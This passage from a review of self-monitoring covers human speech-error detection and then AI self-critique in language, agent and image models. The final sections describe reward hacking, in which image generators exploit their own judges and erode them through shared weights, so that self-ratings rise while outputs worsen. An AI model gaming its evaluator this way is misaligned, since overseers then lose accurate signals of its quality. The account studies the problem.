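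The remaining 54% only approximates a false-acceptance rate, because a speaker may notice an error and let it pass, and because the count leaves out wrong colours that speakers caught before saying them. Even so, 46% is far below the near-perfect accuracy that West and colleagues assumed for people answering questions about their own work, though someone checking a finished text has more time than someone in mid-sentence.

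The speakers made 959 repairs, about one for every three descriptions. In 399 of them they corrected an error, nearly always a wrong word. In another 290 they improved wording that was correct but vague or ambiguous, for example by changing "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". In 236 they hesitated or repeated a word without changing anything. Some of these may have been false rejections, but Levelt notes that the recordings can't show whether they were. In conversation and monologue generally, speakers revise about one utterance in ten, according to an estimate cited in *Speech monitoring and phonologically-mediated eye gaze in language perception and production* (2013).

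### The perceptual loop

Levelt proposed that people check their own speech with the comprehension system they use for other people's. He developed this "perceptual loop" theory further in a 1989 book. It has five steps:

1. The speaker forms a message, such as that the next dot is orange.
2. The production system chooses words, arranges them and prepares their sounds. The speaker has no access to the stages in between, only to the finished plan, which Levelt equates with inner speech.
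3. The comprehension system interprets the inner speech, and then the spoken words, as it would interpret another person's.
4. The speaker compares the resulting meaning with the intended message, which is still in working memory, and also checks for mistakes in grammar and sound.
5. If something doesn't match, the speaker stops, often says "uh", and makes a repair.

A speaker in Levelt's study said "to the ye.., to the orange node". According to this theory, the speaker's comprehension system processed the planned word "yellow", its meaning didn't match the intended colour, and the speaker stopped before finishing the word.

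One argument for the theory is that people can already detect errors in other people's speech, so they need no second system for their own. Levelt also found that in about a quarter of repairs the speaker went on for at least one more syllable after the troublesome word. If a monitor checked word selection directly, it should catch a wrong word as soon as the speaker selects it. Speakers also corrected 57% of wrong colour names at the end of a phrase but only about 15% of some that came earlier in the phrase, as might happen if they listened to themselves a phrase at a time. Levelt did not regard any of this as decisive. A late correction shows that the speaker caught that error by listening, but a different check may have caught other errors earlier.

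### Catching errors before saying them

Much of the later debate concerns inner speech. There is good evidence that speakers monitor it somehow, and *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (Roelofs, 2020) summarizes the main findings. Speakers sometimes stop within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an error, too soon to have heard it. In an experiment by Lackner and Tuller, speakers caught errors even when noise drowned out their voices, and did so faster than without the noise. Motley, Camden and Baars gave people word pairs that became obscene if their first sounds were swapped. People made fewer of these slips than harmless ones, but skin measurements showed a stronger emotional response even when they spoke correctly, which suggests that they had detected and suppressed the slip.

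None of these findings shows that inner monitoring uses comprehension. Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt found more direct evidence by showing people a picture and asking them to press a button if its name contained a particular sound. When people listen for a sound in a spoken word, their speed depends on how far the sound is from the point where only one word in the language still fits what they have heard. The participants' speed followed the same pattern when they silently checked a picture's name, but not when they named the picture aloud. Comprehension can therefore work on inner speech. However, the participants were silent while checking and had been told to search for a sound, so they may have been doing something people don't do while talking.

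### Detecting an error from competition

*Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, 2011) proposes that the production system supplies its own error signal. In this theory, speakers usually detect errors through conflict, which is competition between words, though they may also detect them by listening to their own voice.

Suppose someone wants to name a picture of a cat. Features such as "furry" and "meowing" activate the word "cat", and some of them also activate "dog". After a fixed number of steps, the model selects the most active word and measures the difference in activation between the top two words. A small difference means high conflict, and if the conflict passes a threshold, the monitor rejects the word. The model then repeats the process for the word's sounds.

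The activation levels below are invented, and a difference of less than 0.1 counts as an error. The perceptual-loop column assumes that comprehension works perfectly.

| What happens | "Cat" | "Dog" | Perceptual loop | Conflict monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" wins easily | 0.90 | 0.30 | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Cat" barely wins | 0.56 | 0.50 | Accepts | Rejects a right word |
| "Dog" barely wins | 0.50 | 0.56 | Rejects | Rejects |
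| "Dog" wins easily by a slip | 0.30 | 0.90 | Rejects | Accepts a wrong word |
| The speaker takes the cat for a dog | 0.30 | 0.90 | Accepts a wrong word | Accepts a wrong word |

The conflict monitor measures how close the choice between words was, without using any information about which word was right, so it works only to the extent that errors tend to occur when the choice is close. The perceptual loop compares the word with the intended message, so it can catch an error even when the choice wasn't close. Neither catches the error in the last row, because the message itself is wrong.

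### Evidence from aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. If people detect their own errors through comprehension, patients with aphasia who understand speech poorly should be poor at noticing their own mistakes. The conflict theory predicts that error detection will depend on production skill instead. When the links from meanings to words are weak, several words will be about equally active before both correct words and errors, so that similarity in activation no longer helps distinguish them.

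Nozari fitted a model of word production to a sample of patients and compared its estimates of their production skills with how well they detected their own errors. The estimated production skills correlated strongly with error detection, but measures of comprehension had no significant correlation with it. This is good evidence that production matters, but the lack of a significant correlation doesn't show that comprehension plays no part.

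Huettig and Hartsuiker (2010), in *Listening to yourself is like listening to others*, cite patients with aphasia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease who understood speech relatively well but monitored their own speech poorly. They also cite one patient who monitored well despite poor comprehension.

Roelofs argues that a comprehension-based monitor could produce both patterns, good comprehension with poor monitoring and the reverse. The speaker has to compare the word they understood with what they meant, and brain damage could impair that comparison alone. The production system also feeds inner speech straight into comprehension, so a patient who has trouble recognising sounds from outside might still monitor inner speech. This fits the patient with good monitoring, who had severe auditory agnosia, an inability to recognise sounds. Roelofs's reply defends the theory, but it means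 that a comprehension test no longer predicts how well a person will catch their own errors. It therefore gives hardly more reason than Nozari's account to infer good self-judgement from good comprehension.

Correlations in other small groups are inconsistent. Nickels and Howard found no relation between comprehension and self-monitoring in 15 patients with aphasia. Roelofs reanalysed their data and found that patients who did better on a task with words that sound alike also corrected more of their own sound errors. *Verbal monitoring in Parkinson's disease* (2017) did not find that relation in its patients, but those who were better at detecting a given speech sound did repair more of their errors. That correlation was 0.47, which only just reached statistical significance with about 20 patients.

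The type of error may explain some of the disagreement. In *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* (2020), patients who understood single words better were also better at noticing their own errors of meaning, such as saying "dog" for "cat". Fluency and executive function (the ability to direct attention and control behaviour) predicted how well they noticed errors of sound. Comprehension may therefore matter much more for noticing errors of meaning than errors of sound.

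### Where speakers look while naming a picture

Huettig and Hartsuiker looked for signs that speakers comprehend a word before they say it. About 300 milliseconds after a spoken word begins, listeners' eyes tend to start moving towards a written word that starts with the same sounds. If speakers process inner speech in the same way, their eyes should move like this when they speak, but sooner.

Huettig and Hartsuiker asked 48 Dutch-speaking students to name a drawing shown with three written words. For example, a drawing of a heart (*hart*) might appear with *harp* among the words. Earlier estimates put inner speech 145 to 250 milliseconds ahead of the spoken word, and an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare. Looks caused by inner speech should therefore have started between 50 milliseconds before the speaker began the word and 55 milliseconds after. The students did not look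 more at the similar-sounding word than at unrelated ones until 350 to 500 milliseconds after they began to speak, about when they would have done so on hearing another person. Huettig and Hartsuiker concluded that people use comprehension to monitor their spoken words but not their inner speech.

Roelofs objects that inner speech doesn't have to move the eyes. The written words had no bearing on the task, so the students had no reason to look at them early. In his own experiments, when people needed to respond quickly to an arrow elsewhere on the screen, they looked away from a picture before they began to name it. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why hearing the spoken word drew the students' eyes to the written words, which were just as irrelevant after they started speaking. For Roelofs to be right, inner speech must pass through comprehension without affecting the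 eyes the way spoken words do.

It is also unclear why speakers don't hear an echo if comprehension processes both the inner word and the spoken word a fraction of a second later. Roelofs replies that inner speech lacks the detail of real sound. He also cites an experiment in which people counted aloud while searching for a sound in a word they were silently translating. Counting did not change the pattern of results. This shows that people can monitor inner speech while talking, though the silent word is easier to keep apart from counting than from the same word spoken aloud.

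### Hearing a word one did not say

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real‐Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, made speakers hear themselves say the wrong word. Swedish speakers saw colour words printed in various colours and named the colour of the print, ignoring the word's meaning. They wore sound-isolating headsets that played back their own voices. During the test, the experimenter secretly recorded them saying "grey" (*grå*) and "green" (*grön*). Later, when a speaker said one of these words, the headset blocked it and played the recording of the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

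The analysis covered 155 swaps among 78 speakers. When the recording began within a window of 5 to 20 milliseconds, speakers detected 32% of the swaps, even counting vague suspicions and reports made only after the experimenter had explained the trick. Detection rose to 56% when the timing was less exact.

Speakers accepted the inserted word as their own in 85% of the 91 unnoticed swaps. In 35 swaps, the speaker reported having said the inserted word. In 15, the speaker spontaneously corrected it, for example by adding "I mean grey". In another 27, the speaker reported the word they had really said but later explained that they had been correcting a mistake. The other 14 were unclear. On control trials without a swap, speakers correctly repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

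Speakers accepted 77 of all 155 swaps as their own, or about half, and 57 of the 92 with good timing, or 62%, so the 85% acceptance rate does not apply to all swaps. Lind and colleagues also dropped every trial after a speaker's first detection, because that speaker then knew about the trick. Each speaker could therefore contribute only one detection. Although the trick usually worked on a given trial, the counts imply that 64 of the 78 speakers noticed something odd at some point, if only vaguely.

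The conditions also made speakers more likely to accept the inserted word as their own. The two Swedish words begin with the same sounds, and the inserted word was always the one printed on the screen. Saying the printed word is the slip this task tends to cause. Lind and colleagues expect speakers would distrust an inserted word that made no sense.

They argue that people often start speaking without a fully formed message and listen to themselves to find out what they mean. A companion paper, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014), calls this "self-comprehension". The experiment gives this idea only limited support, because the speakers had a clear idea of what to say. Those who corrected themselves knew that the print was grey but were wrong about which word they had said.

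These speakers produced the right word, heard a wrong one and concluded that they had made an error. In a self-judge, this would be called a false rejection. They compared the word they heard with the one they intended, as Levelt's theory predicts, and correctly detected the mismatch. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that speakers have a reliable internal check on what they are about to say. Either no such check was available while they talked, or what they heard overrode it.

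### Several monitors

The dispute has since moved towards combining mechanisms. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, argues that no single monitor could handle everything from loudness to word choice. Comprehension is suited to checking whether an utterance is clear and appropriate for the listener. A second monitor predicts how speech will sound and feel and compares this with the result, which helps to control the mouth and voice. Monitoring for conflict covers word choice, where Nozari sees no evidence for the two separate sets of word representations that a comparison would need.

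Nozari also cites work by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz on how people with aphasia respond to their own errors. The speakers rejected a word without offering another after 38% of errors of meaning but only 8% of errors of sound. A conflict signal could explain how a speaker knows a word is wrong without having the right one. Comprehension could also explain it, since a speaker may know that a picture does not show a dog but be unable to find the word "cat".

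Roelofs's model avoids the problem of duplicate words by checking whether a recognised word matches the concept the speaker started from. In *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) argues that a monitor counts as comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system, whether or not the checking is conscious. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call a monitor that compares production with comprehension.

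Brain imaging has not settled how adults detect their own speech errors. *Cerebellar and Cortical Correlates of Internal and External Speech Error Monitoring* (2021) tested all three mechanisms by prompting people to make slips. A region of the cerebellum, which the study links with prediction, was more active both when people avoided a likely slip and when they made one. Temporal and medial frontal regions, linked with comprehension and conflict, responded to spoken errors but not in the same way to avoided ones. This counts against the conflict theory, which is mainly about errors that people catch before speaking. But *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production* (2024) points out that tests of inner monitoring have usually involved word choice, while tests of overt monitoring mix wrong words with slips of articulation. A difference between them may therefore reflect the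 type of error rather than the stage at which the speaker caught it.

Comprehension is therefore probably one of several monitors in people, and it can mislead them about what they have just said. These experiments don't show how a neural network behaves, but they suggest a signal that a developer could test alongside a model's evaluation of its own image, namely how close the generator came to choosing something else. In an autoregressive model, that could be the difference in probability between the two most probable codes for each patch of the image. The signal would need careful testing, because several codes may be equally good for a patch of sky, and a small difference there wouldn't indicate an error.

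## Self-critique and revision at the time of use

A speaker who notices a slip can still correct it. A model can do the same with a finished output by criticising it and trying again. This needs no training on the model's verdicts. The model has to start a check, detect the error and then repair it, and a check can also lead it to spoil an output that was right. For one round of revision,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × d × r − a × f × s

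Here a is the share of outputs that are right before revision. The model flags a share d of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. It repairs a share r of the wrong outputs it flags and spoils a share s of the right ones it flags.

Revision can help a weak generator and harm a strong one. Suppose a model gets 60% of outputs right and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If revision corrects half of the flagged wrong outputs and spoils half of the flagged right ones, the model gains 12 percentage points of accuracy and loses 3. With the same rates, a model that starts at 95% gains 1.5 points and loses almost 5.

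### Early results with text

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested revision without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in its context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

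| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies that reported large gains on the same tests had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang, Chen and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. With this method the model revises only its wrong answers, so its accuracy can't fall, and on a multiple-choice test even random new guesses would raise it.

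"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" identifies two other problems with the earlier evidence. First, revision uses several model calls, so a fair comparison is with a simpler method that uses the same number. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each problem reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Second, some initial prompts left out instructions that the model received only during revision. On one writing task, a better initial prompt scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

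These models are three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The three precautions still apply: the model should decide when to stop, the methods compared should get equal computation, and the first attempt should get a good prompt.

### Agents that can run their own checks

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer and decide for themselves when to stop. The researchers found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state on a fresh machine and ran the official grader on it. This let them compare the result of the agent's own check with whether the solution was right.

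| Measure | Average of ten agents | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were right | 31.93% | 12.02% | 49.24% |
| Solutions the agent checked | 99.53% | 99.59% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions the check flagged | 61.43% | 69.75% | 49.60% |
| Flagged solutions that were wrong | 92.65% | 98.69% | 86.93% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% | 29.75% | 64.21% |
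| Detected errors the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65% | 75.46% |
| Final solutions that were right | 57.34% | 26.60% | 78.65% |

Starting a check is not the difficulty. When the agents flagged a solution as wrong, they were also nearly always correct, although random flags would have been correct about 68% of the time because that share of the first solutions was wrong. But only about half of the solutions they passed were right.

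GPT-5.5 flagged a smaller share of its wrong solutions than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did, probably because its remaining errors were harder to notice. But the detection rates cover only the first round of checking, which ends at the first repair. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points, and repairs of errors caught in that round account for only about 19 of those points, so it must also have fixed errors that its first check missed. The labels for where each check began and what it showed came from three language models, which matched human-reviewed labels only 77% to 87% of the time on a small sample.

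Revision improved the scores of all ten agents by 14.6 to 36.5 points, whereas it had made the models of 2023 perform worse. One reason is that a terminal provides evidence from outside the model. In one run, GLM-5.2 wrote a faulty proof that addition gives the same result in either order. The proof checker rejected it and showed which line had failed, and the agent corrected that step. A unified model has no such checker when it evaluates a picture it has generated.

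Practicing on its own mistakes also seems to help a model learn to correct them. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger one check and repair it, then trained the small model only on the checking and repair. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 46.4% to 63.3%, while training on the stronger model's complete runs raised it to only 55.1%. In those runs the stronger model checks its own work, which probably contains different errors from the small model's.

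### Telling a model to look for faults

*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) begins with a small test of how BAGEL criticises its own images. The prompt was for a hand holding scissors, with both casting a shadow on a sunlit wall. BAGEL replied that the image fulfilled the request and obeyed the rules of physics when asked whether it had any mistakes. When told that there were mistakes and asked to find them, BAGEL replied that the shadow's position and shape didn't fit the light.

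This suggests that BAGEL could detect the fault but didn't report it when it could simply approve the image. But this is only one example, and the image did have a fault. If BAGEL also finds "mistakes" in correct images when told to look for them, the instruction has replaced false acceptances with false rejections. Repeating the test on images that people had judged correct would show how often this happens.

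The wording of a review request has unpredictable effects in text as well. On GSM8K, Llama-2's score fell to 43.5% after one review when the model was told to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was told to verify the answer. On CommonSenseQA, asking for problems did less harm than asking for verification.

An image model can report a fault that isn't there. In one example from *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a version of BAGEL trained to revise its images drew the correct number of giraffes, four. It then miscounted them as three and generated an instruction to add another. In later rounds it still reported three, although the image contained five.

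Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *Unison*, tested how well models find faults without being told what to look for. In the first test, a model received an image and a mismatched caption, and had to list the differences and write an instruction to correct the image. In the second, the model edited an image, judged the result and revised it if necessary. In both tests, the model decided when to stop, within a limit of five rounds. Scores are out of 100.

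| Model | Finding mismatches | Quality of the final edit |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 7.2 | 57.7 |
| OmniGen2 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| UniWorld | 46.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.1 | 71.2 |

BAGEL scored 7.2 on finding mismatches but 96.0 on a separate *Unison* test that asked specific questions about images. The two tests use different material, but the gap suggests BAGEL's main difficulty is knowing what to check. UniWorld, by contrast, found mismatches about as well as OmniGen2 but produced much worse edits.

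Liu and colleagues conclude that unified models can improve themselves without supervision. Their main results don't establish this, because they give the quality of the final edit without the quality of the first one. A model that stopped after one good edit could still score well. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage, since both helped write the captions and prompts for the benchmark.

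### Asking about one thing at a time

A second test in *AlphaGRPO* compared two ways of scoring an image. The prompt specified a tree partially hiding a bench behind it, and only one of two images met this condition. The judge, an external model called Qwen3-VL, gave both images the same score when asked to rate each from 0 to 10, equivalent to 0.848 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it was asked "Does the tree partially hide the bench?", its probability of answering yes was 0.592 for the wrong image and 0.914 for the right one.

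The specific question ranked the images correctly, but a judge that accepted anything above 0.5 would have passed both. The test is therefore better evidence for using such questions to choose between images or compute a reward than for using them to decide whether to release a single image. It also covers only one pair of images. MirageCheck's use of narrow questions on medical images is broader evidence that such questions help.

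Huang, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a training reward. A language model first breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions about what the image should contain, then adds questions about its visual quality. Where possible, the questions refer to visible evidence. For a cup of hot coffee, the judge has to say whether steam is rising from the cup. Qwen3-VL answers each question, and the method computes

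score for one question = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

reward = √(average content score × average quality score)

If ten content questions each score 0.95 and the average quality score is 0.90, the reward is 0.92. If one object is missing and its question scores 0.05, the reward falls only to 0.88, because that score is averaged with nine high ones. GRPO can still use this difference, since it compares images for the same prompt, but the flawed image might still clear a fixed pass mark.

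BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 84.0 to 85.1 after training with this reward and fell to 81.7 after training with Qwen3-VL's overall ratings. Qwen3-VL supplied both rewards, so the difference came from how the researchers questioned it. Because Qwen3-VL is an external model, AlphaGRPO isn't one of the self-reward methods described earlier.

To teach revision, the researchers gave BAGEL the lowest-scoring image in a group and had it write a critique and draw a new version. Any revision that failed to score higher than the original received the lowest reward in its group. Without this rule, GRPO can reward a revision that made the image worse if the other revisions were even worse. The rule raised the long-prompt score on TIIF, the instruction-following test, from 77.8 to 79.5, and the GenEval score from 83.7 to 84.2.

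Using critique and revision after training raised the GenEval score further, from 84.2 to 88.2, and the score on short TIIF prompts from 79.1 to 83.9. BAGEL wrote the critiques itself. But it was never taught when to stop revising, because the training always started from the worst available image and would have counted even an unchanged copy of a good image as a failure.

### Learning to repair a picture

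The most detailed measurements of image revision come from UMM-Reflection, Fan and colleagues' method for BAGEL. In each round, the model inspects its image, writes a critique and either requests an edit or declares the image finished. It can make up to three edits.

Training had two stages. BAGEL first imitated 29,529 examples in which GPT-5.5 wrote the critiques and two other models drew and edited the images. It then practised by reinforcement learning, making 16 separate series of revisions from the same starting image. GenEval's detectors scored every image, and the same reward trained both the critiques and the edits:

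reward = final score + 0.3 × all improvements + 0.3 × improvements other than the largest − 0.5 × all losses − 0.5 if the model stops on a wrong image

The table shows results on GenEval's 553 prompts. The accuracy figures average its six categories.

| Version of BAGEL | First images right | Final images right | Wrong images repaired | Right images spoiled | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
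| No training, made to edit three times | 71% | 77% | 27.6% | 3.6% | 3.00 |
| Imitation only | 70% | 72% | 20.6% | 6.5% | 1.65 |
| Imitation only, made to edit three times | 70% | 72% | 28.8% | 9.7% | 3.00 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 73% | 84% | 64.9% | 8.8% | 3.00 |

The first row is the closest to pure self-critique, and it contradicts the pessimistic results from 2023. BAGEL improved its images without any training on revision. Its score also rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on WISE, the test of world knowledge, and from 0.49 to 0.52 on T2I-CompBench++. However, BAGEL made a set number of edits, so it did not have to recognise when an image was right.

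Imitation taught BAGEL the format of a critique but made its revisions less useful. Reinforcement learning then tripled the repair rate. Some of the GenEval gain may come from training on the detectors that GenEval uses for scoring. But the score on WISE, which GPT-4o grades, rose from 0.63 after imitation to 0.74 after reinforcement learning, so the improvement isn't limited to those detectors.

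The gain from revision also holds when computation is equal. Three revisions require four images in total, so Fan and colleagues compared revision with generating four images and having BAGEL's understanding branch choose the best. In a version of BAGEL that reinforcement learning had already improved at drawing, choosing among four images raised accuracy from 76% to 80%, while revision raised it to 84%. The case for revision is weaker for BAGEL without this training, because three edits gained only about as much as choosing among four images did for the improved version.

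Much of the learning concerned what to write in the edit instruction. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the instruction, keeping the faulty image, the drawing weights and the random noise fixed. Repeating the original prompt repaired 20.5% of the images, the instruction from the imitation stage 21.4%, a complete list of the prompt's requirements 27.6%, and the instruction learned through reinforcement 48.4%. A useful critique therefore has to be both true and something the generator can carry out.

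Training helped with some kinds of error more than others. Accuracy on prompts about position rose from 55% to 89% over the three edits, but accuracy on counting remained at 67.5%. A critique also cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. When asked for the currency of the world's second-largest economy, the model misidentified that economy as the United States and drew dollars in all three edits.

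### Knowing when to stop

The fully trained model could stop whenever it judged an image to be finished, but it always continued to the limit of three edits. Editing every image can make some worse even when average accuracy rises. The model spoiled 8.8% of the images that were right at first, and its score on single objects, the easiest category, fell from 100% to 95%.

The reward encouraged this. The model lost 0.5 for stopping on a wrong image and earned no bonus for stopping on a right one, so stopping was never worth any risk of being wrong. The bonus for repeated improvements could also reward unnecessary changes. If an image's score goes from 0.2 to 1, down to 0.4 and back to 1, the model earns 1.30, compared with 1.24 if it stops when the score first reaches 1. Accuracy rose in every round, so the model can't have done this often.

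Fan and colleagues also tried rewarding correct stops and penalising edits to images that were already right. The model then stopped too early. After 500 training steps, accuracy was 79% instead of 82%, and 112 of the 116 final failures were wrong images that the model had accepted. The model could suggest useful edits but couldn't reliably tell when no more were needed.

They nevertheless argue that BAGEL already knows whether its image is correct. A simple classifier that read the understanding branch's internal activity ranked a correct image above an incorrect one about 80% of the time, and this figure hardly changed during training. But the classifier had learned which patterns to look for from GenEval's verdicts. BAGEL's own decisions don't necessarily use that information, as the 112 accepted errors show.

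The training did little to improve BAGEL's judgement. The original version picked a correct image for 437 of the 553 prompts, and the fully trained version, choosing from the same sets of four images, did so for 440. Revision can improve almost entirely through better repair, which leaves the false-acceptance problem unsolved.

### Giving the decision to another model

An external judge should avoid own-error dependence, but it can still miss errors. In another experiment by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 inspected images from untrained BAGEL and decided whether to request an edit or stop. It accepted 67 of the 163 images that were initially wrong (41%). BAGEL's edits fixed 45 of the 96 images that GPT-5.5 rejected (47%).

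Those 45 repairs are 27.6% of the wrong images, the same share that BAGEL repaired when it criticised itself and had to make three edits. Final accuracy was slightly higher with GPT-5.5 as the critic, at 79% against 77%, probably because GPT-5.5 left more of the correct images alone. A much stronger critic therefore added little when BAGEL still had to make the edits.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge to locate errors as well as detect them. When the judge rejects an image, it draws a box around the faulty area. One training reward measures how closely this box overlaps the correct one, so an explanation that merely sounds convincing doesn't increase it. The true-or-false verdict has a separate reward, because a combined reward would give no credit for locating an error unless the verdict was also right.

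The judge scored 0.680 on ViVerBench, a test of visual checking, compared with 0.654 for the Qwen3-VL model it started from. Its score on counting was only 0.565. In use, the judge sends the generator a box and an instruction to add, delete or modify something, then checks the new image. The judge decides when to stop, with a limit of ten rounds.

| Generator and test | No revision | Original Qwen3-VL as judge | OmniVerifier-M1 as judge |
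|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, WISE | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Image, T2I-CoreBench | 0.589 | 0.629 | 0.690 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, WISE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, T2I-CoreBench | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.800 |

T2I-CoreBench tests complex composition and reasoning. For Qwen-Image, a separate system called RePlan carried out the edits. The judge's special training accounted for about half of Qwen-Image's gain on WISE and more than half of its gain on T2I-CoreBench. The improvement for GPT-Image-1.5 shows that even an imperfect judge can help a strong generator. But Zhang and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, so they would need to compare revision with choosing among the same number of images to show that revision was the better use of computation.

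### Image products that check their work

Self-checking has also become a selling point for commercial image systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* says the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, can verify its own work, and MacRumors reported much the same. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) emphasises deeper analysis of the task and the use of current information.

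The model does some of that reasoning before it draws anything. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*, Google's Nano Banana Pro can do the same. Planning can prevent mistakes, but only inspecting the finished image can catch mistakes made during drawing, such as BAGEL's omission of the words "I Have a Dream".

OpenAI's published miss rates for Images 2.0 cover content policy violations. They don't measure how often the system notices it has drawn the wrong number of objects, or how often its corrections succeed. The claim that a product double-checks its output establishes only that it starts a check. The terminal agents started one in more than 99% of cases but still missed nearly four in ten of their errors.

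## What happens when a generator is optimised against its own judge

Pan and colleagues trained X-Omni against its own judgement for 12,000 steps and found steady gains. In October 2026, Chen and Pan reported self-verifier capture in two other unified models, whose ratings of their own images kept rising while the images got worse on outside measures.

Self-verifier capture is a special case of reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models that answer questions about images can earn reward by relying on language patterns and neglecting the picture. In accounts of reward hacking, the judge is usually assumed to stay fixed during training, but training a unified model can change its judge too.

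### Exploiting the judge and rewriting it

A generator can exploit a judge that never changes. Suppose a prompt asks for a cat looking out of a window, and the judge scores pictures slightly higher when the cat faces the viewer. GRPO makes higher-scoring pictures more common, so after enough training most cats will face the viewer. The judge had this bias from the start, but it did little harm while such pictures were rare.

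Judge rewriting requires shared weights. Chen and Pan's training treats each reward as a fixed number, so no gradient (the signal that tells each weight which way to move) passes through the judge to make it more generous. But an update that makes high-scoring images more likely also changes weights that the judge uses to read images. The next verdicts therefore come from a slightly different judge:

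generator = drawing weights + shared base + φ

shared judge = shared base + φ

frozen judge = shared base

Here φ is a small set of added weights, which training adjusts while the base stays fixed. Training the generator can also change the judge. Han and colleagues found that Janus-Pro's judgement improved when they trained it only to generate images, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the judge will change for the better.

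### Four training runs that differ only in the judge

Chen and Pan separated the two effects with Scale-RAE, which combines a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 2.4-billion-parameter image generator. The generator produces a latent, a compressed numerical version of the picture that a decoder turns into pixels. The language model can read the latent directly, so it can judge the picture without decoding it. The reward is the raw score it gives to the word "Yes" when asked if the latent matches the prompt. A training step took 2.5 seconds with this self-judge and 10.4 seconds when an external model judged every finished picture.

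The experiment tested two kinds of judge. The semantic judge uses the yes-or-no question just described. The denoising judge adds noise to the latent and measures how well the image generator can remove it, which reflects the model's confidence in the image. Chen and Pan ran each judge with the shared weights, which changed during training, and with a frozen copy of the original weights. All four versions trained the same generator weights for 2,000 steps, with 12 images per prompt, and each was repeated with five random seeds. A difference between the shared and frozen versions must therefore come from the judge.

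| Judge | Weights it reads | Change in GenEval (points) | Change in DPG-Bench | Variety of images (1 = before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | not reported | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | not reported | 0.56 |

Freezing the judge prevented only about a fifth of the drop in GenEval score. Most of the drop came from the generator exploiting weaknesses the judge already had before training began.

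During training, Chen and Pan also tracked scores from a panel of three external models (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward) that predict which images people will prefer. In every run with the semantic judge, the self-reward rose and the panel's score fell. The gap between the two changes was larger in every run with a shared judge than in any run with a frozen one, which would happen by chance once in 252 times. This is imperfect evidence that the shared judge got worse, because the gap would also widen if the judge started scoring images higher overall but could still tell good images from bad ones equally well.

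A fixed test gives better evidence. Before training, Chen and Pan collected 300 prompts, each with one latent that matched it and one that didn't. The original judge scored the matching latent higher with probability 0.812 (chance is 0.5). The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because it wasn't updated, while the shared judge fell to a median of 0.630 and did worst on near misses, at 0.585.

The denoising runs show that self-reward doesn't always lower prompt-matching scores, even when it makes a model's images less varied. But these runs are a weaker control than they appear, because the denoising reward rose by only 0.2 during training, compared with 3.8 for the shared semantic judge. The generator may not have optimised against the denoising judge enough to expose its flaws.

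### Images that look normal but don't match

Captured images were not visibly broken. They fell within the original model's normal range on a measure of how likely it was to produce them. In one example, a white truck had become a van.

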